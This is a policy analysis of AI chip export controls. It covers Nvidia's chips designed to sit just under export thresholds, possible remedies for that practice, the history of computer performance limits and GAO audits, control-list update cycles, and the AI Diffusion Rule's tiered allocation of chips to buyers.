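A company designs to the threshold when it makes a chip as useful as possible while keeping every measured number just under the limit. This is legal, and any published limit gives companies a reason to do it. Nvidia's chips for China are an example.

The table lists the published specifications of Nvidia's server chips, along with TPP and density calculated from them. Memory and interconnect speeds are in gigabytes per second.

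| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory | Links to other Nvidia chips | US rule of 2022 | US rule of 2023 | EU list of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,000 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,000 | 400 | Free | Controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,830 | 19 | 3,350 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,830 | 19 | 3,350 | 400 | Free | Controlled | Controlled |
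| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 | Free | Free | Free |

#### From the A800 to the H20

The controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect that October. A chip needed a licence only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The A100, then Nvidia's main AI chip, met or slightly exceeded both thresholds. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similarly slowed version of the H100, followed in 2023. Even with its ordinary connection to the server included, the H800 exchanged data at about 530 gigabytes a second, still below the threshold.

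Slower links turned out to be a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers reprogrammed part of each chip to manage traffic between chips more efficiently.

In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security stopped using interconnect speed as a test for which chips to control. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made total processing performance (TPP) sufficient on its own to bring a chip under the controls, and added a performance density threshold for smaller chips. Nvidia's A800 and H800 both needed export licences from then on.

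Nvidia responded with three new chips, each just under a different limit. The H20 had a TPP of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which the lower band begins for less dense chips. The L20 had a density of about 3.1, just below the limit of 3.2. The L2 had a TPP of about 1,540, just below the minimum of 1,600 for any data-centre chip to be covered.

#### How the two chips score

The H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore

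989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

and its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. (Nvidia's data sheet also advertises twice that speed for calculations that skip zeros. Exporters have to ignore that figure.) The H100 is more than three times above the American limit of 4,800 and well above the EU's 6,000.

The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 2,370. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, with most of the arithmetic units switched off, so its performance density is 2.9. At that TPP, Nvidia needed a die of at least 740 square millimetres to keep the density below 3.2. A chipmaker can therefore meet a density limit by using a larger die, though this costs more. The H20 also does not meet either of the EU's tests.

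None of these tests involves memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100 and leave its links at full speed. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100 for training, but one H20 was better than one H100 at answering a modest number of users at a time.

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit to enable AI, she would control it the next day. Nvidia's H20 went on sale in China in 2024, but the government did not act until April 2025, when it sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could not sell. By August the government had agreed to license H20 sales for 15 per cent of the revenue, still without changing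 the published cut-offs.

The H20 was arguably a success for the 2023 rule if the purpose was to slow the training of new models. The rule was meant to allow some chips, and those that Chinese buyers got had a small fraction of the H100's power for training. The case is much weaker if the purpose was to limit how widely a rival can use the models it already has. The trouble with the H20 came mostly from its memory bandwidth, which the rule did not limit.

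### Comparing the remedies

#### Adding parameters

The simplest response would be to add a limit on memory bandwidth, and the January 2026 terms show that officials can write one. Their definition of "total DRAM bandwidth" adds up the bandwidth of every path between the processor and its main memory. Memory reached through another chip has to count as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so a designer cannot leave it out of both. Some chips, such as those of the American company Groq, keep the model in memory built into the logic die instead of using main memory. Their DRAM bandwidth is zero, so the limit would not cover them, though Groq's chip has a high enough TPP to need a licence anyway.

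A limit on memory bandwidth alone would hinder scientific computing, since simulations of weather or fluids often depend more on memory speed than on arithmetic. NEC's VE30, a Japanese processor for such work, has more than half the memory bandwidth of an H20 but a TPP of only about 300. A rule that counted memory bandwidth only above a minimum TPP would exempt it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would use memory and interconnect measures only for secondary checks, because they find them too complex and variable for a clear trigger. That seems right for deciding when to pause a training run, which is their subject, since the bottleneck changes from one model to the next. The argument is weaker for an export list, because a chip's bandwidth is printed on its data sheet and a laboratory can check it.

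More tests make a rule harder to follow. One company that commented on the 2022 rule complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that others would refuse legitimate sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations in 2023. As part of that change it stopped using interconnect speed as a test, which later helped the H20 stay within the limits.

#### Measured benchmarks

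Officials could instead test how fast a chip trains or runs real models. MLPerf already provides such tests, and chipmakers submit results to promote their products. A benchmark would have shown how well the H20 answers users' queries. It would also avoid restricting gaming cards and scientific processors that have strong specifications but run large models badly.

Under export controls, though, a maker that wants to avoid a licence gains from a low score, and it can lower the score with software and raise it again after the sale. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. Even honest results would go out of date as buyers improved their software. A test of the H800 in early 2023 would probably have understated what DeepSeek later did with it. Finally, a company can work out a chip's TPP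 before finishing it, but it can run a benchmark only on the finished chip, after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the design.

Laboratories have a narrower role under the January 2026 rule. They check a sample from each batch to confirm that the TPP, the bandwidths and the memory capacity are no higher than the exporter declared. The council could give laboratories the same role and use performance benchmarks only to decide whether its formulas still make sense.

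Laboratory checks help only when the exporter submits the chips openly. A dishonest designer can give a manufacturer false specifications for a chip it has ordered. In January 2025 BIS therefore told manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip needs a licence unless a trusted designer vouches for it or the finished package falls within a transistor limit, generally 30 billion. An H100 has 80 billion. Transistor count is a poor guide to AI performance, but a designer cannot easily misstate it to the manufacturer, which can estimate the count by multiplying the area of the die by the density of its own production process.

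#### A sliding scale

Under fixed limits, a tiny difference in performance can decide whether a chip is controlled. At a performance density of 2.9, a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400 fell into the lower band of the American controls, while one with a TPP of 2,399 was not controlled. A sliding scale instead tightens the limit on one property as another improves.

The *EU list of dual use items* (2025) already does this for quantum computers, which calculate with fragile units called qubits. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs a licence only if its error rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower, while one with 100 to 199 qubits needs a licence if its error rate is 1 in 1,000 or lower. The error threshold continues to rise in steps with the number of qubits, and machines with 2,000 or more need a licence whatever their error rate. This prevents a maker from avoiding controls on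 a much better machine by making it slightly worse on one measure.

For AI chips, TPP and memory bandwidth could replace qubits and errors as the measures. For example, members might control every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, every data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 and more than 1,000 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, and every data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,200 and more than 2,000 gigabytes a second. The H20, with a TPP of 2,370, would need a licence. Nvidia could avoid this by halving the chip's memory bandwidth. The new chip would answer a single user about 40 per cent more slowly than an H100. Nvidia would still be designing chips to fit the thresholds, but it would gain much less by doing so.

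The hard part is choosing how much weight to give memory relative to arithmetic, because the right balance depends on what buyers use chips for, and this changes. A scale set in 2022, when most attention was on training, would probably have given memory too little weight.

#### Discretion for regulators

Discretion is the fastest remedy because officials can stop a particular chip without finding a formula that covers it. The 2023 rule gave them some discretion. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "grey zone" of chips below the new limits that exporters had to report in advance, so that the government could restrict any it thought defeated the rule's purpose. The letter about the H20 went further because it applied to a chip that met every published test.

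But a government can use discretion to loosen controls as quickly as to tighten them, as the H20's history between April and August 2025 shows. Companies also find it hard to plan when a chip that passes every test can suddenly lose its market. A council would have to decide who holds this power. If each member could act alone, a member might use it against a foreign competitor's chip, much as CoCom members suspected one another of doing. If all members had to agree, they could no longer use it quickly.

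A temporary hold might be a workable compromise. Any essential supplier could stop exports of a chip just below the limit for, say, 90 days, but it would have to explain publicly which property of the chip the existing thresholds had missed. The hold would then lapse unless the members voted to change the threshold.

#### Costs to other buyers

All these remedies depend on separating AI chips from similar products, and gaming cards are the hardest to separate. The American rules exempt chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, but only below a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a version for China with about a tenth fewer processing units to bring it under the limit. The 4090 is exempt under the EU's limit of 6,000, but the newer RTX 5090, at about 6,700, is not, because the data-centre condition applies only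 to the EU's lower range.

The exemption depends partly on how the maker intends a card to be used, but buyers may use it differently. Chinese workshops have refitted 4090s with more memory and new cooling so that they fit into servers. Removing the exemption would stop some of this, but it would also require licences for many ordinary cards. A higher TPP limit for gaming cards, combined with a limit on their memory bandwidth, would restrict players less. Most gaming cards have less than 1,000 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, and they need far less than a server that runs large models.

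Scientists are more exposed, because TPP fully counts 64-bit arithmetic, which simulations often need but AI developers rarely use. A chip that does 75 trillion 64-bit operations a second reaches a TPP of 4,800 even if it does nothing else well. AMD's MI250X, which powers the American supercomputer Frontier, scores about 6,100 on its 64-bit arithmetic alone, although it can also train AI models. The council could count only operations of 16 bits or fewer, which would exempt a chip built only for simulations. Officials would then have to make sure that nobody could use the 64-bit units for lower-precision work.

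The controls have caused fewer problems for ordinary data centres, largely because they take density into account. Intel's 60-core server processors from 2023 include units for AI arithmetic, and at 2 gigahertz they reach a TPP of nearly 2,000. But their dies cover about 1,600 square millimetres, so their density is only about 1.2, and they need no licence under 3A090. If the council relied on TPP alone and lowered the limit to stop chips like the H20, it would also restrict the processors that run company databases and websites. Density therefore belongs in the formula, even though it is the metric least connected to AI capability.

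## Writing the control list and keeping it current

Once the members had agreed on thresholds, they would have to put them into a control list that exporters and customs officers could use, and revise it as chips improved. Governments have done this for ordinary computers since the 1990s. Their first measure of computer speed became outdated, and its replacement did not count the kind of arithmetic that AI now depends on.

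### How an entry works

The EU controls AI chips under the code 3A501.a.16. The 3 stands for electronics, one of ten categories in the EU list, and the A for equipment and components. The other letters are B for production and test equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, meaning know-how such as blueprints and manuals. The 501 places the entry in the EU's own 500 series. The American list uses the same categories and letters, so its entry for AI chips, 3A090, also starts with 3A. If the council kept this system, exporters would not have to reclassify everything they sell.

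The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) covers integrated circuits with a TPP of 6,000 or more in a one-sentence entry, followed by much longer technical notes. Under these notes, exporters have to add up the scores of all the processors on a chip and use the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.

One of the notes contains a mistake. It gives two examples of chips that reach the limit, one doing 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the other 300 trillion 16-bit operations:

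750 × 8 = 6,000

300 × 16 = 4,800

The 16-bit example is probably left over from the American rule, whose limit is 4,800. An exporter with a chip that scored 5,000 could have read the note and applied for a licence it did not need. Checking the arithmetic in the draft would have caught the error, and the council would need someone to do this.

A note limits the lower band of the EU's chip controls to chips designed for data centres. According to National Law Review, the note defines a data centre as a facility that houses, connects and runs equipment for storing, processing or transmitting data, together with its power and cooling. A university's server room would seem to fit. Because the limit depends on what the chip was designed for, a data-centre chip in this band needs a licence even if the buyer wants to put it in a desktop computer.

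General notes at the front of the list apply to every entry. They cover used goods as well as new ones, which will matter more as data centres replace their older AI chips. They also stop exporters from avoiding controls by putting a listed component inside an unlisted product, if the component is the product's main element and the buyer could feasibly remove it. The notes exempt published information and basic scientific research, so an engineer can post a paper on chip design without permission.

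### What a list of chips alone would miss

A buyer who cannot get AI chips directly may be able to get something that contains them or helps make them. The table shows the main EU entries that cover such items.

| Item | EU entry | What a buyer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, circuit boards and components containing the chips | 4A507 | Use the chips without buying them separately |
| Masks, which carry a chip's circuit pattern | 3B501 | Have a factory elsewhere print the chips |
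| Chipmaking tools | 3B501 | Build a factory |
| Software for designing chips with the newest type of transistor | 3D006 | Design better chips |
| Production know-how | 3E001 and 3E505 | Get more working chips out of a factory |

Servers are the most obvious gap, because contractors build most AI chips into servers before the final buyer receives them. The EU's 2026 update extended the server entry to analogue computers, which calculate with continuously varying signals. Few people train AI on these machines today, but a designer could otherwise have used one to stay outside the entry.

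Masks take up little space in a shipment, and a single set can print many chips. The EU's 2025 entry covered masks for EUV machines, and the 2026 update added masks designed for any controlled chip. The newer test is better because Chinese factories cannot buy EUV machines and print their best chips with older equipment.

The longest additions in 2026 concern chipmaking tools. *Check your material master* (2026), the German software company AEB's guide for exporters, places them under 3B501. They include machines that deposit very thin layers of molybdenum or ruthenium and two types of machine for cleaning wafers one at a time. Others are used in EUV lithography to apply and develop the light-sensitive coating, inspect masks for defects, make the masks' mirror layers and trim the printed patterns. A list that covered only chips would omit all of this equipment.

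Small details in these entries can decide whether a product worth tens of millions of euros needs a licence. A lithography machine's resolution, for export control purposes, is

resolution = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture describes how much light the lens gathers, and K is a constant that the list sets. ASML's best machines below EUV use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. The older Wassenaar entry sets K at 0.35, which gives a resolution of 50 nanometres, just outside its limit of 45. The EU's newer entry sets K at 0.25, and the same machine scores 36 nanometres. A further condition on how precisely the machine lines up one layer with the next leaves out older models. Thus a change of 0.1 in a constant helped to bring much of ASML's business outside EUV under control.

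Linked entries can also cover too much. Category 4 has a general entry for know-how, which automatically applied to quantum computers when the EU listed them in 2025. A year later the EU removed most of that know-how from the list, keeping only the know-how for making qubit devices and the electronics that control and read them.

The EU list seems to have no control on high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, since National Law Review's summary of the 2026 additions doesn't mention one. The United States has had such a control since 2024, and memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. The EU's entry for design software is narrow. In the 2025 text, it covers only software specially designed for transistors whose gate surrounds the channel on all sides. The H100 has an older type of transistor, so the entry doesn't cover ordinary software for designing a chip like it.

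How much the council needs to list depends on its purpose. A criminal group won't build a chip factory, so a council worried about dangerous users could list chips, servers and little else. If the aim is to keep a rival behind, chipmaking tools may matter more than chips, because the rival needs them to make the chips it can no longer buy. A council enforcing a cap on AI training would also need to list tools, to stop a factory outside the agreement from secretly supplying chips. Tool entries take the most work to maintain, because each new production process needs new machines.

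### The limits on computers

For more than a decade export control officials measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), usually with two limits. Computers above the Wassenaar Arrangement's limit were on the common list. The United States set a separate, higher limit for sensitive countries, and a listed computer below it could go to a civilian buyer there without an individual licence. In 1996 there were 50 such countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

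Both levels rose quickly. In January 1996 the American level was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. President Clinton raised it to 28,000 for all buyers in August 2000 and to 85,000 in January 2001, and President Bush announced an increase to 190,000 in January 2002. Wassenaar's members agreed in December 2000 to raise the common level from 6,500 to 28,000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002) put the new common level into American law in March 2002, when the United States already allowed sales to China at three times that level.

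In December 2005 Wassenaar's members replaced MTOPS with another measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). They raised it to 1.5 in December 2009, and it is now 70. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Category 4—Computers* shows that Hong Kong, which copies the list, changed the line containing the limit in 2006, 2010, 2013, 2015, 2021 and 2023.

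The doubling time of a limit is the time that passed divided by the number of doublings. For the American level between January 1996 and January 2002,

72 months ÷ log₂(190,000 ÷ 7,000) = 72 ÷ 4.76 ≈ 15 months.

| Limit | Start | End | Increase | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US level for sensitive countries, civilian buyers | 7,000 MTOPS, January 1996 | 190,000 MTOPS, January 2002 | 27-fold | 15 months |
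| The same, from August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS, August 2000 | 190,000 MTOPS, January 2002 | 7-fold | 6 months |
| Wassenaar limit for computers | 0.75 WT, December 2005 | 70 WT, by 2023 | 93-fold | About 2½ years |
| Wassenaar limit for related software and know-how | 0.04 WT, December 2005 | 24 WT, by 2025 | 600-fold | About 2 years |

American officials raised the threshold faster in 2001 than in 1996 because they were catching up with the market and responding to companies that wanted to sell, not because computers were improving four times as fast. The slower increases after 2005 are partly due to the new measure, which left out most of the ordinary machines whose sales had created the pressure to raise the threshold.

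#### Why the measure changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains what was wrong with MTOPS. The formula was hard to calculate, and it scored large machines built from cheap, widely available processors too high compared with specialised supercomputers. Many of those supercomputers used vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once and were more useful for weapons research. The new formula is

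APP = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

with speeds in trillions of 64-bit operations per second. At the 2005 limit, a vector machine needed a licence at about 0.8 trillion operations a second and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion.

Officials had considered adding memory or interconnect bandwidth to the formula, but found that these were hard to define or relied on data that manufacturers kept secret. Most AI chips' data sheets now list both, which weakens that objection.

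APP leaves out operations shorter than 64 bits because officials saw no security benefit in counting them. Home-computer processors had gained fast units for short operations, for uses such as video, and these units had inflated their MTOPS scores by up to a factor of two. AI developers now train their models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and a chip with no 64-bit units has an APP of zero, however fast it trains a model. TPP counts the short operations again.

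This would have been hard to foresee in 2005, and TPP could fail in a similar way if developers' needs shift again, for example towards memory. The council should therefore review both the measure and the threshold every few years.

When the United States switched its performance measure from MTOPS to APP, officials converted some old limits by finding a processor that scored close to the old limit, calculating its APP and rounding up. At the time, one American control, aimed at countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism, still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386, a processor from 1985.

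### What the auditors found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the computer controls several times. *Export Controls* (2000) judged them ineffective because they applied to single machines. A buyer who could not get a licence for a computer above 28,000 MTOPS could freely buy many weaker ones and connect them. Engineers had already built such clusters from ordinary parts, some reaching about 70,000 MTOPS.

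The auditors found that the necessary skills were available worldwide. One computing centre in India, which was on an American blacklist of organisations that might divert goods to weapons programmes, advertised a new system based on clusters. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory said that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between machines by hand. A technical committee that advised the Commerce Department had looked at three other ways to measure a single computer, but none would have solved the problem.

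The Defense Department disagreed, concluding in October 2001 that a cluster could not do what a single high-performance computer could. This was reasonable for some military simulations, in which processors must exchange data constantly over what were then slow connections. The conclusion does not hold for AI, because developers train all their large models on clusters. Engineers can also make up for weaker chips, as DeepSeek recently did when it trained a model on slowed-down H800s.

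The switch to APP did not deal with clustering either. Under its notes, exporters must not add together the performance of computers connected by a local network, so a hall full of linked servers counts as many separate small machines. A technical limit on individual chips or servers cannot fix this, so the council would also need to limit how many chips each buyer receives.

#### How officials justified the increases

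A 1998 law required the president to explain each increase to Congress. The explanation had to cover whether foreign companies already sold computers of that speed, what military uses such computers could have, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO found the explanations inadequate in 2000, and its later reviews found much the same.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had asked for a change in August 2001. In December the White House told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one by May 2002. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. Commerce Department officials had not formally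 studied foreign availability because "industry had made its case informally".

Another argument in the explanation was that fast computers would be of little use to countries without experience in applying them to weapons. The explanation did not cover China and Russia, which had that experience. The State Department conceded several of GAO's criticisms but maintained that clustering had made such controls unworkable. The Commerce Department rejected the findings.

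GAO was checking whether officials had met the law's requirements, not whether 190,000 was too high. Computers of that speed became common within a few years, so the decision was arguably early rather than wrong. But raising a limit a year or two ahead of the market lets buyers get machines they could not have got elsewhere. GAO noted that sensitive countries had had difficulty building computers of that speed themselves.

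The United States also acted without the agreement of the other Wassenaar members, and State Department officials warned that this could make future agreements harder to reach.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the explanation for the change to APP had not fully met the three requirements either. GAO had earlier proposed that Congress step in, without result. But after GAO recommended a panel of experts, a group from government and industry met in 2004 and agreed on the APP formula, according to GAO's record of its recommendations. Companies therefore helped produce both the bad forecast and the better formula. In 2001 officials had largely taken the companies' word, but in 2004 the companies had to persuade a panel of specialists.

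### From agreement to national law

A change that members agree to does nothing until governments write it into their own laws. The table gives five examples.

| Change | Agreed | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: computer limit to 28,000 MTOPS | 1 December 2000 | 5 March 2002 | 15 months |
| US: change to APP | December 2005 | 24 April 2006 | 4 months |
| US: computer limit to 1.5 WT | December 2009 | June 2011 | 18 months |
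| EU: Wassenaar list of 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 15 November 2025 | 11 months |
| EU: Wassenaar changes of 2025 | December 2025 | 20 November 2026 | 11 months |

The change to APP was quick because American officials had proposed it and done the preparatory work before the vote. The 2009 change was slow even though it was a simple increase. The law required the president to notify Congress 60 days in advance, but the Bureau of Industry and Security records that the notice went out only on 7 February 2011, 14 months after the agreement. Most of the delay therefore came before the 60-day waiting period began.

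The EU updates its control list more slowly than the United States at its fastest, but more regularly. According to the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026), a working paper was ready by 25 January, and officials from the member states discussed it two days later and again in April. The Commission adopted the text on 14 September, and the two-month period for objections followed. Countries that copy the EU list update theirs even later. Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026) notes that Norway amends its list only after the EU's has taken effect.

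When a control is relaxed late, exporters lose some sales and have more paperwork, but a delay in tightening one gives buyers months to stock up. They can see exactly what to order from the public steps in the EU's procedure.

### An update cycle for the council

The council could hold a yearly review with fixed dates. By the end of March, its staff would publish figures on the best chips and how many each maker had sold. Members would submit proposals in April and vote in June, and every member would apply the new list from 1 January. The six months after the vote should be enough for the American notice to Congress and the EU's objection period, but the Commission would have to begin drafting before the vote, because in 2026 the EU took five months to go from the member states' commitments to an adopted text.

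Relaxations could wait for the common date. Tighter limits on chips should start sooner, as soon as the essential suppliers can apply them together.

#### Emergency additions

The EU already has a quicker route for urgent cases. A member state can put an item on its own national list, and other member states may then require licences for it too, without drafting their own entry. The Netherlands began controlling some of ASML's older machine types in 2023, two years before the EU list covered them. The Commission published the national lists together in July 2026 (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026).

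A council could let any essential supplier add an item to an emergency list in the same way, and the others could follow within days. An emergency entry would lapse after 12 months unless members voted it into the main list, so each would come up at a yearly review. Emergency entries would suit new tools and materials, which take time to describe properly. For a chip designed to sit just under a limit, the 90-day hold suggested for the thresholds would be enough.

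#### Automatic expiry

The limit based on the Intel 386 lasted so long because nobody had to renew it. If each entry lapsed after, say, three years, the members would have to decide whether to keep it.

Expiry is risky in a group that works by consensus, since one government could end a control by refusing to renew it. Even under the voting rule suggested for the council, a main supplier could veto a renewal because its companies wanted the sales. It would be safer for only the numerical limit to expire, while the entry stays on the list. If members could not agree on a new limit in time, a formula they had approved in advance would set it.

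#### Indexing

Wassenaar's members have used something close to an index. In 2005 they set the limit for software and know-how at 0.04 WT because chipmakers expected to be making a 0.0384 WT processor by the end of 2007.

For AI chips, the members would have to choose which chip the limit should follow. When the American limit of 4,800 took effect in 2023, it was about 30 per cent of the H100's TPP. If it had stayed at 30 per cent of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip, the release of the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, would have raised it to nearly 11,000, and the A100 would have fallen below it. Under such a rule, Nvidia could loosen the controls on its older chips by releasing a faster one.

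A council that wanted to keep a rival behind should set its limit at the performance of the rival's best chip. For China in 2025, that would have meant a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000 to 13,000, the estimated figure for Huawei's Ascend 910C. Nvidia's H100 would have stayed under control, but China could have bought any number of chips up to that limit. That would have been far too generous, given how few 910Cs Huawei could make.

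An index on chips would not work for a council worried about dangerous users. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given model falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit that followed it would drop from 4,800 to about 530 in two years and cover ordinary server processors, some of which already reach nearly 2,000. That council would do better to keep the limit on each chip steady and lower the number of chips a buyer can have without close checks.

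#### Foreign availability

American regulations already test whether a control still works by asking whether foreign suppliers offer products of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make it ineffective. Huawei's chips would meet the quality criterion if the limit were set below their performance, but they would not meet the quantity criterion, because Huawei's expected output for 2026 is about 4 per cent of Nvidia's in H100-equivalents.

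The council could avoid the mistake of 2002 by counting deliveries over the previous 12 months, not announcements. This need not be expensive, as GAO did much of its check by contacting ten companies and asking a market research firm for shipment figures. The staff should also work out what a buyer could build by linking uncontrolled chips, which the American explanations in 2000 left out.

Any member that proposed a higher limit would submit this evidence, along with an account of the likely military and criminal uses of the chips the change would free from control. The staff would check that the file was complete before members could vote. For years, American law required the president to give a similar explanation, but an incomplete one did not stop an increase from taking effect.

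## Classifying buyers and setting quantities

A control list specifies which chips need a licence, but not who should get one or for how many chips. None of the four export control regimes has tried to settle those questions jointly. The United States has tried twice on its own, first with a worldwide system that it announced in January 2025 but never enforced, and since 19 November 2026 with a narrower one.

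### Ways to sort buyers

| Sort by | What officials need to know | How a buyer gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Where the chips will go, and how well that government polices re-exports | Orders through a company in a more trusted country |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent company | Who owns the buyer, through every layer of companies | Moves its head office or hides its owners |
| Named firm | Which firms have misused chips before | Registers a new company |
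| Certified data centre | The site's owners, security, staff and customers | Passes the inspection, then rents chips to someone else |
| Use | What the chips are doing, for as long as they run | Declares a harmless use and changes it later |

Sorting buyers by country takes the least work, because officials make one judgement about each government instead of thousands about companies. It is also the crudest method. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) points out that for years American rules put the United Arab Emirates, a close security partner, in the same groups as countries likely to pass goods on to others.

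Classifying buyers by where they are headquartered addresses the simplest way around export controls, buying through a subsidiary abroad. BIS found that Chinese companies were doing this, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Since November 2023, a company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence for advanced chips wherever it is located. BIS still had to restate the requirement in May 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.

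But a company can move its headquarters. G42, an Emirati technology group, may receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that G42 will lose this right on 6 April 2027 unless it becomes an American company by then. A Chinese company could similarly try to become Singaporean to get better treatment. Officials therefore have to check who controls a company as well as where its headquarters are, and control is much harder to document.

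Blacklisting punishes known offenders, but a blacklisted firm can set up a subsidiary under another name. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Two months later, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

Governments care most about how chips are used, which is also the hardest thing to check. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues that selling chips gives a government much less control than renting them out. An exporter cannot take a chip back or control its use after delivery, whereas a cloud company sees how much computing each customer uses and can cut the customer off. The paper proposes that cloud companies identify their large customers, as banks do, and report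 risky ones to the government. It opposes a complete ban on Chinese customers, arguing that this would push China to build its own capacity or rent elsewhere. The scheme would show how much computing a customer uses but not reliably what it is for, since a heavy user might be training a weapons model or a translation tool.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration combined most of these methods in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the rule aimed to keep the technology from hostile states and make sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". It sorted countries into three tiers.

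| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The United States and 18 partners: ten EU countries, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
| Middle | Around 150 countries, including Poland, Portugal, Israel, Singapore and India | Limited by a national allocation, with exceptions |
| Barred | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran | Officials would normally refuse |

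To count as trusted, a buyer had to be in a trusted country and have its ultimate parent in one, so a Polish company's data centre in Germany would have counted as a middle-tier buyer. Trusted buyers signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips on to companies outside the trusted group or let such companies train the largest models on them, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

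#### The national allocation

Each middle-tier country had an allocation of 790 million TPP (the measure of processing power behind the American chip limits) for the three years from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the allocation came to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

Officials would normally approve licences until a country had used up its allocation and then refuse the rest. A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its allocation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* (2025).

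Fifty thousand H100s running at full speed with 8-bit numbers could do the arithmetic of Grok 4's training run in about two months. If all 150 or so countries had used their full allocations, they would have bought the equivalent of 7.5 million H100s over three years, about a third of what Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026 alone. The limit would have mattered mainly to countries that wanted to host very large data centres.

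#### What the allocation left out

Much of the supply would not have counted towards a country's allocation. A company could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) confirms that these small orders did not count. Gibson Dunn explains that the limit covered a buyer's total orders from all suppliers, so a company could not exceed it by splitting its orders. But thirty companies that appeared unrelated could have bought as many chips in one year as the allocation allowed the whole country in three.

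Large data-centre operators could apply for their own approval. Companies from trusted countries could get a single approval to build almost anywhere outside the barred countries. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their chips in trusted countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. A cloud company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 in Portugal, more than Portugal's allocation.

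Operators from middle-tier countries needed a separate approval for each country they built in. They also had to accept audits and meet requirements on ownership, physical security, supply chains, staff and acceptable use, which filled more than two pages of the Federal Register. In return, each could buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS set the limits to keep these operators about a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

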